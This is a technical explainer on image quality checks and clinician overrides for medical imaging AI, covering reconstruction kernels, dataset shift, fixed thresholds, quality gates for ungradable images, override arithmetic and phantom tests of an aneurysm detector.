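# Image quality control and clinician override in medical imaging AI

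## How medical imaging AI works and where quality checks and overrides fit

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses a medical image, such as an X-ray, a CT scan, a photograph of the retina or a digitised tissue slide, and returns a result relevant to the patient's care. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, and according to Knowable Magazine about three-quarters of them were for radiology. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a preprint review, cites a count by Sivakumar and colleagues, who found prospective testing, meaning tests on incoming patients, for only 33 of 717 radiology devices that the FDA had authorised up to June 2024.

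Hospitals therefore need their own safeguards. Image quality control consists of checks that prevent people from trusting AI results based on unsuitable images. An override is a clinician's decision to reject, correct or add to an AI output so that the output does not determine the patient's care. Where these safeguards can be applied depends on how an image moves through the hospital.

### From scanner to signed report

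A chest CT for lung cancer screening begins with a technologist, who positions the person, asks them to hold their breath and starts the acquisition protocol, the settings and steps that produce the image. A breath at the wrong moment blurs the lung bases, and a scan range set too short cuts them off. The technologist can repeat the scan immediately, which exposes the person to more radiation, but anyone who notices the fault later has to call the person back. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) studied 300 low-dose scans from Tianjin, all from one Siemens scanner model. They excluded 35 scans with missing reconstructions, incomplete images or poor quality, but a screening service would still have to give those people a result.

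The scanner's computer next turns the raw data into images using a reconstruction kernel, a filter that trades sharpness against noise. One scan can yield several versions, and the Tianjin scans came with medium-soft, sharp and soft ones. The researchers ran the same commercial product on each (AVIEW LCS, version 1.1.39.14, from the Korean firm Coreline Soft). They compared its results with the agreed reading of two radiologists on whether a scan held a "risk-dominant" nodule, the spot in the lung that determines follow-up. Of the 111 scans with such a nodule, the AI flagged 77.5% from the medium-soft images and 31.5% from the sharp ones, although both sets were made from the same raw data. With the medium-soft kernel, going from 1 mm to 2 mm slices lowered the rate only slightly, to 74.8%.

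On the sharp images, the AI still detected 82.0% of the nodules, compared with 87.4% on the medium-soft ones, a difference within chance. The main problem was mislabelling. Among 62 nodules that the researchers could match for type, the AI classified 46 solid ones as calcified. The study's rules exclude calcified nodules, so scans with this error counted as clear, which accounted for 58 of the 76 misses. A radiologist would have seen a reassuring label and nothing to suggest that the image was unsuitable. The study tested one product on one scanner, without pathology results, and lists Coreline Soft among its affiliations, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other software. But the kernel differences behind the drop are common. *CT acquisition protocols in lung cancer screening* reports that kernels vary greatly among the centres worldwide that responded, while slice thickness stays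 between 0.625 and 1.50 mm.

The scanner saves each version as a series of files in the DICOM format (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine). Each file holds the pixels and a header. *Technical Challenges of Enterprise Imaging* describes how the header organizes identifying and technical details by patient, study, series and image. The files go to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), and a router sends selected series on to the AI. The router can easily send the wrong series, and the mistake is hard to notice. The Tianjin radiologists searched for nodules on medium-soft images and measured them on sharp ones, so both series belonged in the same study. If a router had sent the sharp series, the AI would have analyzed the images on which it missed two-thirds of the positive scans.

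Routers mostly rely on the image header, which can lack the information they need. At University Hospital Essen, Wen, Quinsten and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization*, found no entry on contrast enhancement for 413 of 963 CT series (42.9%), though only four lacked an entry for the reconstruction kernel. For chest X-rays, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the series description named the projection in 56.5% of 22,274 images, and that relying on it would have meant treating a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of those.

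The router is thus a natural place for a quality gate, which stops, flags or reroutes an image before anyone uses an AI result on it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement from five radiology societies, recommends software that recognises the content of a series from the pixels. Wen and colleagues built such a system, which selected series correctly in 217 of 222 cases. However, it sorts kernels only into soft and hard, which would probably catch the sharp Tianjin series but may be too coarse to separate soft from medium-soft. That distinction can matter, because Mao and colleagues found that on 2 mm slices the AI agreed with the radiologists on nodule type in 60.4% of matched nodules with the soft kernel and 78.2% with the medium-soft one.

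AVIEW proposes candidate nodules in one stage and discards false ones in another, then outlines each remaining nodule and assigns it a type. Products of this sort compute a score and count an output as positive if the score is above a cut-off called the operating threshold. The maker or the site sets this threshold, and it stays fixed even if a change in the images shifts the scores. Size limits can also keep the software from marking a lesion. AVIEW treats anything above 30,000 cubic millimetres as a mass and not a nodule, so it left a 65-year-old man's lesion of 39,810 cubic millimetres, roughly 4 cm across if round, unmarked in every reconstruction. Brady and colleagues advise sites to try a product on local images and adjust its parameters before clinical use. Sites can discover limits like this one during such a trial, known as acceptance testing.

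The AI results then go back to the radiologist. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a hospital system in which overlays are added to the study in the PACS, a radiologist reviews them, and a dictation command inserts the structured results into the report. By contrast, *A novel reporting workflow for automated integration of artificial intelligence results* reported in 2024 that most common detection tools showed their findings in a separate window and the radiologist copied them over by hand, which can introduce copying errors. Brady and colleagues noted the same year that most PACS did not let radiologists edit AI results. In 2026, *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* still described uneven support for structured results, with some systems relying on overlays and screenshots.

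The imaging department's last chance to stop an error is when the radiologist signs the report. Many installations send the AI's result straight to the PACS, where referring doctors may open it before then without knowing how accurate the product is.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The results on the medium-soft, 1 mm images from Tianjin illustrate the usual accuracy measures. "Present" and "absent" refer to the radiologists' agreed reading, and the target is a nodule that needs attention, whether or not it is cancer.

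| | Nodule present | Nodule absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 86 | 24 | 110 |
| AI negative | 25 | 165 | 190 |
| Total | 111 | 189 | 300 |

Sensitivity is the share of scans with the condition that the AI marks positive, here 86 of 111, or 77.5%. Specificity is the share of scans without the condition that the AI marks negative, here 165 of 189, or 87.3%. Positive predictive value is the share of the AI's positive results that are correct, here 86 of 110, or 78.2%.

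When the AI flags a scan, the radiologist mostly wants to know the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. In Tianjin, 37% of the scans had a risk-dominant nodule. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same but only one person in a hundred had the condition, the AI would flag about 78 true cases and 1,257 false ones among 10,000 people, a positive predictive value of about 6%. For this reason, Brady and colleagues tell sites to look at predictive values for their own disease prevalence.

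No single measure is safe to rely on alone. On the sharp images, the AI's false alarms fell from 24 to 17 and its specificity rose from 87.3% to 91.0%, but the number of missed scans rose from 25 to 76. A department that tracked only false alarms would have mistaken the sharp kernel for an improvement.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) as the threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. For BriefCase, a product that flags suspected collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* gives a sensitivity of 94.2%, a specificity of 90.8% and an AUC of 0.969, from 139 positive and 480 negative cases. The sensitivity and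 specificity apply at one threshold, but the AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. If a new machine raised every score by the same amount and the threshold stayed the same, the AUC would remain 0.969 while false alarms increased.

### Kinds of output and what overriding them means

Worklist triage software looks for an urgent condition and draws attention to the case. Under the US definition, which FindLaw reproduces, it does not mark a location on the image or remove cases from the queue, and ordinary reading remains the default for every case. Some products do not reorder the list. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage, for example, only attaches a flag, according to the FDA record that Innolitics republishes. Triage errors cause delays. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) cites a simulation in which prioritisation cut the average wait for a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1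 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest wait could grow unless the system had a safeguard. Clinicians override triage by restoring a case's place in the queue. They can easily send a false alarm back, but pulling an unflagged scan forward is harder because nothing on the screen prompts it, so somebody has to know that the patient is getting worse.

Some imaging software marks possible findings on the image. The FDA (2026) cleared one such product, Fujifilm's Synapse Lung Nodule AI, on 27 May 2026. According to its record in Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, the product requires slices thinner than 3 mm with both lungs in view, and it is not intended to distinguish benign nodules from malignant ones. The radiologist overrides the software by rejecting a mark or adding a finding that it missed. To catch missed findings, the radiologist must search the whole image as if the marks were not there.

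Diagnostic software also characterises a finding, and a clinician overrides it by rejecting or replacing that judgement. A RevealDx product, for example, rates lung nodules of 6 to 15 mm found by chance on CT. Its record, republished by Innolitics (2026), excludes use in lung cancer screening, on images obscured by artifacts and on scans with slice spacing above 5 mm. Using it on nodules from a screening tool would therefore fall outside its indications. The limits on artifacts and spacing are written quality requirements, and a site has to decide who or what checks each scan against them.

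Measurements more often need to be corrected than rejected. The nodule may be real but its outline wrong, in which case the radiologist redraws the outline or replaces the measurement. The choice of kernel also affects measured volume. *Impact of deep learning image reconstruction on volumetric accuracy and image quality*, a 2024 study with a phantom (a manufactured chest that a scanner can image repeatedly), reports larger volume errors with the lung kernel than with the soft-tissue kernel at every dose. Since follow-up compares volumes between visits, a change of kernel could be mistaken for growth.

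An autonomous result takes effect without a clinician reading the image first. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes a partly autonomous approach to breast screening, which Ng and colleagues simulated on more than 280,000 mammograms. The AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first, and a second human read the mammograms on which they disagreed. This made up to 87% of second readings unnecessary. In a fully autonomous system, the override has to come before or after the result. It comes before through abstention, where the software withholds its output and hands the decision to a clinician, and after when a doctor who doubts the result asks for a human reading. Brady and colleagues want regulators to demand deeper evidence as autonomy increases.

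### Recording an override and switching a product off

An override helps the next clinician only if the hospital's systems pass it on. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025), a trial specification from the standards body Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise, provides a format for this. The reviewer marks each result as accepted, modified, rejected, or added because the AI missed it. Other codes cover results that nobody assessed or that the reviewer could not assess. The reviewing software then stores a corrected set containing only the confirmed results, along with a status record that also lists the rejected ones. The archive hides the original set from clinical view, but staff with special access can still retrieve it for quality work.

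The format lets a reviewer keep a nodule but reject its diameter, provided the AI delivers the two as separate items. The reviewer can accept or reject a screenshot or PDF only as a whole, so a radiologist who disagrees with one of five marks on a screenshot must either discard the four good ones or let the bad one stand. IHE also leaves open whether to record how serious a rejection is. Until the format records severity, rejection counts will not distinguish harmless false marks from dangerous ones.

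Switching a product off for a whole service is a separate act from overriding one patient's result. The people who run the department usually make that decision, and it affects patients whose scans nobody has opened yet. It needs a fallback, meaning enough readers to work without the software, and preferably a stop rule, meaning a condition fixed in advance under which the site suspends the product. A radiologist who changes "calcified" to "solid" corrects one scan, but in the Tianjin figures the same correction came up in 46 of 62 nodules. In that situation the fault lies with the series that reaches the AI, and the remedy is to reroute the images or suspend the product until someone has done so. Case-level records can reveal such a pattern, and IHE lists alarms based on the number of rejected findings over time as one use for them.

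### Images from other specialties

While a CT scanner still holds the raw data, staff can reconstruct the images with another kernel without exposing the patient to radiation again. Other types of imaging differ in who acquires the images and what a repeat involves.

A technician, nurse or trained assistant usually takes retinal photographs, often in a clinic with no eye specialist present. Checking image quality within seconds lets them retake a poor photograph while the patient is still in the chair. If the patient has a small pupil or a cataract, even repeated attempts may produce only ungradable images, which are too poor for a person or software to read.

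In digital pathology, a laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue removed from the body. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* lists specimen preparation, staining and digitisation as sources of variation. The laboratory can rescan a blurred slide or cut a new section if tissue remains in the block, but replacing a poor biopsy requires another procedure.

Ultrasound depends most on the operator, who moves the probe and chooses which views to keep. Repeating a view during the examination is easy and involves no radiation. Afterwards, a reader has only the stored images, and no software can recover an area the probe never passed over. Skin photographs may come from a dermatologist with a magnifying lens or a patient with a phone, so lighting, distance and focus vary widely. A retake takes little effort if someone asks for it before the picture goes to the AI.

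## Theory: why image changes move AI output and when overriding helps

An AI product can perform worse in a hospital than in testing because the images differ, the patients differ, or both. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can do harm when the other is present.

### Acquisition shift and changes in the patients

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, separate the causes of shift by tracing how an image is produced. The scanner turns a patient's true anatomy, Z, which nobody sees directly, into an image, X. The AI then predicts a target, Y, such as the presence of cancer. Each kind of shift changes a different probability, such as P(X∣Z), the probability of an image given the anatomy.

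| Shift | What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | How anatomy appears in the image | P(X∣Z) | A new scanner or protocol |
| Prevalence | How common the condition is | P(Y) | Screening instead of a specialist clinic |
| Population | The patients' anatomy | P(Z) | Older patients |
| Manifestation | How the condition alters the anatomy | P(Z∣Y) | Tumours found earlier, so smaller |
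| Annotation | How people label the same image | P(Y∣X) | A different grading scale |

Under acquisition shift, the same body would produce a different image. In the Tianjin lung scans, only the reconstruction settings changed, but usually several things change together. Castro and colleagues imagine a prostate cancer model trained on high-resolution MRI scans of mostly younger men and then used on ordinary scans of older men. If image quality and age are correlated in the training data, the model may learn to treat image quality itself as a predictor of cancer.

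*The silent trial* describes a case in which both the patients and their images changed. A kidney ultrasound model lost much of its accuracy when researchers ran it on new patients without using the results in care. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of them had an obstructed right kidney, and their images looked different even after the same preprocessing. Telling the model each patient's age and whether the kidney was the left or right one improved its ranking of cases only slightly.

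Researchers can also create a shift by discarding poor images. Castro and colleagues treat selection by image quality as similar to acquisition shift. A study that drops blurred or incomplete scans measures accuracy on cleaner images than the clinic will supply.

Papers use the term "covariate shift" differently. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, use it for changes in both scanner and patients' sex. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also lists scanner differences among the causes of covariate shift, but Castro and colleagues apply the term only to population shift. Readers therefore have to check what the researchers varied to know whether a method handles a new scanner.

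The AI's output alone is often not enough to identify why it changed. In a group where 5% have the disease, a hypothetical AI with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 14% of patients. If the prevalence doubles to 10%, it flags 18%. But it would also flag 18% if the prevalence stayed at 5% and a new scanner raised the false-positive rate from 10% to 14.2%. This and the other worked examples here are original calculations using invented numbers.

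Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested a remedy for the first case on 30 public medical image tasks. They trained research networks and then varied how common each class was in the test images. Cut-offs tuned on the development data did not carry over to the changed test sets. Adjusting the scores to the estimated new prevalence reduced the average cost of errors by 25% without new labelled images. However, the method assumes that images of each class still look the same, and a new scanner changes how they look.

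Roschewitz and colleagues (2024) warn that such an adjustment can badly damage an AI's performance when the real cause is a change in the images. With 250 mammography exams, a test on the AI's outputs detected 25% of simulated changes in the mix of scanners, while tests on features extracted from the images detected at least 80%, except when the feature extractor was an untrained network. The output test was better at detecting changes in prevalence. Their full method runs both tests, estimates the new prevalence, and resamples the old images to match it. If the image features still differ after resampling, the images themselves have changed.

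### Why a fixed threshold can fail while the AUC stays the same

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged. Such a transformation can still move scores across a fixed operating threshold, which changes how those cases are classified.

Suppose healthy people's scores follow a standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.28 then flags 10% of them. Suppose also that diseased people's scores have the same spread but a mean of 2. If a new machine moves every score by the same amount, the results are:

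| Change in every score | Healthy people flagged | Diseased people flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 2% | 51% | 0.92 |
| None | 10% | 76% | 0.92 |
| +0.7 | 28% | 92% | 0.92 |

An upward shift is easy to notice because the recall rate among healthy people almost triples. A downward shift is more dangerous because the AI misses half of the disease while false alarms fall, as they did on the sharp Tianjin images.

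Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found this pattern in real mammograms. They trained a research model and set its threshold on images from Hologic machines, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then tested it on images from three makes of machine not represented in its training data. The AUC held up on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. When they simulated a software update that sharpened the images, the balance shifted immediately, much as a real update of the mammography machines in Aberdeen disturbed a breast screening AI.

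On the IMS Giotto machine, the team's correction raised the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity, minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE machines, the index stayed at about 0.60 and 0.64 with or without correction, even though the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted there too. In the invented example, an upward shift of 0.7 likewise lowers the index only from 0.66 to 0.64 while false alarms nearly triple. A site that monitors only a single combined measure could therefore miss the change.

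To correct the shift, the software ranks the scores from each machine and maps each new score to the old score with the same rank. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new machine were enough. But this assumes that roughly the same share of patients have the disease in both sets. If a clinic really had started to see more cancer, the mapping would push the extra high scores back down. The paper advises against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unknown. Its affiliations include Kheiron Medical Technologies, a company with an interest in mammography AI.

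No mapping of this kind can help if the AI can no longer tell sick from healthy in the images. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five kinds of network on one of three public sets of retinal photographs and tested them on the other two. The mean AUC fell from 0.913 on a network's own dataset to 0.702 on the others. Resetting the threshold using a labelled tenth of the new images raised specificity from about 0.51 to 0.67 but lowered sensitivity from about 0.73 to 0.61. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the two, rose only from 0.616 to 0.639.

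Those datasets differ in patients, cropping, labelling and cameras, so acquisition shift does not explain the whole loss. Colour seems to explain part of it, because matching the images to a reference colour distribution raised the AUC on new datasets to 0.755. The datasets were small, with 485 to 705 images each, and the networks were not commercial products.

The Tianjin results also look like a loss of information, not just a shifted threshold. If the AI's scores followed two normal curves of equal spread, its sensitivity and specificity would put the curves 1.9 standard deviations apart on the medium-soft images but only 0.9 apart on the sharp images. A threshold shift alone would not have changed that gap. The calculation is rough because the product's result also depends on its nodule labels.

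*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tries to correct the change earlier, in the model's internal representation of a slide. In simulated data designed to be sensitive to image acquisition, the correction reduced the rate of flipped grades from 57% to 16%. It made no difference when only 60 patients were available for calibration.

### What a quality gate does to the patients it stops

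A quality gate avoids the problem by not using the AI on unsuitable images. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) traces this idea, called abstention, to Chow's work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Coverage is the share of cases the AI answers. A stricter gate usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among answered cases.

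The standard measure, selective risk, is the share of accepted cases that the AI gets wrong. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that it covers only accepted predictions. It therefore does not measure what happens to the patients whom the gate stops, which in a screening programme can matter more than the AI's own mistakes.

Suppose a service photographs the retinas of 1,000 patients. Of these, 200 have ungradable images, and 20 of the 200 have disease. Of the 800 with gradable images, 40 have disease. The AI has a sensitivity of 90% on gradable images, so it finds 36 of the 40. If the service sends the patients with ungradable images home, it finds 36 of the 60 patients with disease, a programme sensitivity of 60%. If it refers them all, it finds 56 of the 60, or 93%, but 180 of them go to an eye clinic unnecessarily.

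Retaking ungradable images gives a better trade-off than referring all of those patients, if the retakes work. Suppose retakes make half of the images readable, and disease is equally common in both halves. The AI finds 9 of the 10 diseased patients in the readable half, and the programme refers everyone in the other half. The programme then finds 55 of the 60 diseased patients, one fewer than with referral alone, and unneeded referrals fall from 180 to 90 plus any false alarms in the readable half.

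The same 1,000 patients can also yield very different published accuracy figures. If the AI has 90% specificity on the gradable images, the results depend on how a study counts the ungradable ones:

| Ungradable patients counted as | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 90% | 90% |
| Negative | 60% | 92% |
| Positive | 93% | 73% |
| Wrong in every case | 60% | 73% |

Studies use different rules for ungradable images. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis, excluded ungradable images from its pooled accuracy. *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy*, an Australian study, counted images the AI could not grade as positive, because national guidelines call for a referral when the back of the eye cannot be seen. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*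 recommends the strictest rule, "intention to diagnose" (the last row of the table).

The choice to include or exclude unreadable images also has a large effect outside eye screening. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of heart scans, accuracy was 87% excluding the 78 of 285 vessels that the readers could not evaluate and 66% including them.

In the invented clinic, disease is twice as common among ungradable patients as among the rest. It is unclear whether that is realistic, but some causes of a poor photograph, such as cataract and small pupils, become more common with age and years of diabetes. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports cataracts in 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders in India could not grade.

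*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* followed 3,567 people whose first images were ungradable. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. The true share with retinopathy could be from 10% to 38%, depending on how many of the last group had it. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* checked the records of 799 American Indian and Alaska Native patients with ungradable images from 2013 and 2014 who later had a full eye examination. Sight-threatening disease was not substantially more common among them. But even if the 200 patients with ungradable images in the example had only the same 5% rate as the others, sending them home would reduce programme sensitivity to 72%.

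Many gates also rely on a score and a threshold, which can shift. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) set a confidence gate to pass half of the images. On a different dataset, the gate passed 126 of 614, or 20.5%. After a second check, 83.7% of the images went to a radiologist, and the system suggested no biopsy for only six. All six were benign, but six cases are too few to show that the suggestion is safe.

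That gate erred by rejecting good images, which created extra work. The Indian eye software made the opposite error and flagged only 4 of the 50 ungradable eyes. A site testing a gate needs to know both how many good images it rejects and how many bad ones it accepts.

### When overriding lowers error

Some unsuitable images will get past any quality check, and the clinician then has to decide whether to trust the AI's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Overriding a wrong output is a hit, and overriding a correct one is a false alarm.

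Three quantities determine whether overriding helps. Let e be the AI's error rate, w the probability that the clinician overrides a wrong output, and r the probability that the clinician overrides a right one. In a yes-or-no task, overriding a wrong output corrects it and overriding a right one spoils it. The error rate after overriding is

e(1 − w) + (1 − e)r.

The first term is the wrong outputs that the clinician accepts and the second is the right outputs that the clinician spoils. The total is lower than e only if (1 − e)r is smaller than ew, which means that

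w/r > (1 − e)/e.

Overriding reduces total errors only if more than half of the overrides fall on wrong outputs. With an error rate of 5%, the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases and right in 950. A clinician who corrects 40 of the 50 errors breaks even if they also spoil 40 of the right answers, which is only 4.2% of them. To reduce errors, the clinician must therefore override wrong outputs at more than 19 times the rate of right ones. The ratio must exceed 99 for an AI that errs in 1% of cases and 4 for one that errs in 20%.

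This helps to settle an apparent conflict in the research on human oversight, although much of that research comes from outside medicine. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-welfare hotline. The staff were less likely to follow the software when it displayed a wrong risk score, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews studies from several fields and concludes that people are usually poor at judging when to depart from an algorithm.

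Both can be right. The hotline result suggests that w was larger than r, but with an accurate AI that isn't enough for overriding to help. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who judged whether statements were deceptive reached 76% accuracy with advice from a model that was 90% accurate, so they would have done better by following it every time.

A product's error rate depends on the images it analyses. On the Tianjin medium-soft images the AI was wrong on 49 of 300 scans, so overriding would have needed a ratio above 5.1 to help. On the sharp images it was wrong on 93, and the required ratio fell to 2.2. A quality flag therefore has some value even when it does not block the result, because a clinician who learns that the AI has analysed an unsuitable series has good reason to override more readily. But a poor image can also make the AI's errors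 harder for the clinician to see, which lowers w.

A radiologist who rejects a wrong measurement may replace it with another wrong one, so w should count only overrides that end in the right answer. The formula treats w and r as fixed, although tiredness, time pressure and screen design can change both.

### What the override rate hides

Hospital logs readily yield the raw override rate, which is

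ew + (1 − e)r.

The override rate counts good and bad overrides together. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 cases with an AI that is wrong in 50, and each overrides 59 outputs, a rate of 5.9%. The first corrects 40 errors but changes 19 correct outputs to wrong ones, which leaves 29 errors, 42% fewer than the AI made alone. The second corrects 10 errors and introduces 49, which leaves 89, or 78% more than the AI made alone.

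Medication alerts are a real example of the same problem. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. In one study, covering 2009 to 2011, doctors overrode 77.4% of drug-allergy alerts and 78.0% of alerts about kidney function. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones.

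w and r also can't be determined from the final accuracy of the human and the AI together alone. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), accuracy stayed close to 66% under three ways of presenting the AI's advice, while two changes in how people relied on it cancelled each other out.

A site can find out whether overriding helps by checking the overridden cases against later tests or an independent reading. If more than half of the overrides were correct, overriding lowered the number of errors. Estimating w also requires a sample of accepted outputs, because they include the errors that nobody noticed. With both samples, a site can estimate e, w and r separately.

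*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance, but notes that agreement with the AI does not by itself show how the advice influenced the person. A radiologist who accepts a wrong output may have made the same mistake without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more narrowly, as abandoning a correct first decision for wrong advice. Measuring this requires a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's output, and cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start provide no evidence either way.

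### When misses cost more than false alarms

So far every error has counted the same. In screening, a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary recall, so overriding a positive AI result and overriding a negative one need separate conditions. Godau and colleagues use expected cost, which multiplies the frequency of each kind of error by its penalty and adds up the results. The same method works for overrides.

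Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI finds 40 and misses 10, and it raises 40 false alarms among the 950 healthy patients. Its overall error rate is again 5%. A clinician who overrides a negative result may rescue one of the 10 missed patients or create a false alarm among the 910 whom the AI correctly cleared. A clinician who overrides a positive result may remove one of the 40 false alarms or dismiss one of the 40 true findings. The ratio of w to r that each kind of override must exceed is:

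| Override | Both errors cost the same | A miss costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a finding the AI missed | 91 | 4.6 |
| Dismissing a finding the AI flagged | 1 | 20 |

For an added finding, the ratio is 910/10 times the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. For a dismissed finding, it is 40/40 times the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. Using the single figure of 19 obscured this difference. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, adding findings is worthwhile when more than 1 in 21 are real, but dismissing them is worthwhile only when more than 20 in 21 are false. It would make sense for a department to make findings easy to add and to ask for more care before dismissing them.

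The relative harms of missed disease and false alarms also determine where the AI's threshold should be. If its scores were accurate probabilities and a missed case were 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the AI should flag every patient with more than a 4.8% chance of disease. Acquisition shift can make those probabilities unreliable. In the 2023 mammography study by Roschewitz and colleagues, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes was 0.13 on the original machine and 0.29 on a new one. Correction reduced the gap on the new machine to 0.14.

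Choosing the cost ratio is harder than using it. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, a study of CT screening for bowel cancer, notes that few studies have quantified these costs. Data from Dutch breast screening do show what a service gives up at different thresholds. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* analysed 40,829 screening records read by 21 radiologists, with a recall rate of 2.33% and 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 screens, or about 2.6 false alarms for each cancer found. This is an average, and a service moving its threshold needs to know how many extra false alarms come with each additional cancer found. In the Dutch data, moving the operating point either missed a substantial number of cancers or found relatively few more.

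## Laboratory tests with phantoms and altered images

A laboratory test changes the image while the anatomy stays the same. Researchers can scan a phantom with different settings, reconstruct one patient's raw data in two ways, or alter stored images on a computer.

### An aneurysm detector and a head phantom

Goelz, Laudani and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose*, tested software from the Israeli firm Aidoc designed to detect brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. The team, from the Charité and other German hospitals, ran the test between April and July 2024 and did not report the software's version number. Their phantom imitated the head of a patient injected with contrast agent and contained three aneurysms: one of 4 mm on the middle cerebral artery; one of 4 mm on the anterior communicating artery, close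 to the bone at the base of the skull; and one of 2 mm on the basilar artery.

The team used 21 radiation doses, from 0.47 to 20.09 milligray (mGy), and two reconstruction methods. Filtered back projection is the older method and calculates the image directly from the raw data. Iterative reconstruction, the department's standard, refines the image in repeated steps to reduce noise. Three scans for each combination made 126 in total. The AI marked the aneurysms in this many of them:

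| Aneurysm | Iterative (63 scans) | Filtered back projection (63 scans) | All 126 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cerebral, 4 mm | 60 | 57 | 117 (92.9%) |
| Anterior communicating, 4 mm | 52 | 42 | 94 (74.6%) |
| Basilar, 2 mm | 3 | 0 | 3 (2.4%) |

With iterative reconstruction, the AI marked both 4 mm aneurysms in every scan at 8 mGy and above. Below 8 mGy, it marked the aneurysm near the bone consistently only at 5 and 6 mGy. With filtered back projection, it marked that aneurysm unreliably below 7 mGy and also missed it in at least one of the three scans at each of 15 and 19 mGy. The AI missed both aneurysms in nine scans at the lowest doses. It marked no false aneurysms, but Aidoc's companion algorithm for blocked arteries raised four false alarms at 2 and 3 mGy.

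The misses at 15 and 19 mGy are surprising because a higher dose normally gives a cleaner image. Goelz and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few images taken at unusual doses or reconstructed with filtered back projection, but Aidoc does not disclose those data. The misses may also be due to chance. The AI consistently marked the aneurysm at the doses between these two, so its score may have been close to the operating threshold, where small differences between scans can change the result.

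Before analysing a scan, the product checks for technical faults such as motion, metal artifacts, too small a field of view or too little contrast agent. All 126 scans passed, including the nine in which the AI then found nothing. The paper's list of faults does not include noise or unfamiliar reconstruction methods, which were what varied in this test. A hospital should therefore ask a vendor which faults its quality gate detects.

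Five neuroradiologists with 9 to 24 years of experience also looked at every scan. They reported the middle cerebral aneurysm as visible in 629 of 630 readings, the anterior communicating one in 621 and the basilar one in 601. Above 2 mGy, they reported all three as visible every time. However, their task was easier than the AI's, because they were asked whether each of three known aneurysms was visible, while the AI had to find them. The result therefore does not prove that they would have found a 2 mm aneurysm in a patient. Their quality ratings may matter more for a hospital. They rated the two reconstruction methods equally, although the AI marked the aneurysm near the bone ten fewer times with filtered back projection. A radiologist looking at those images would have had no reason to expect a worse AI result.

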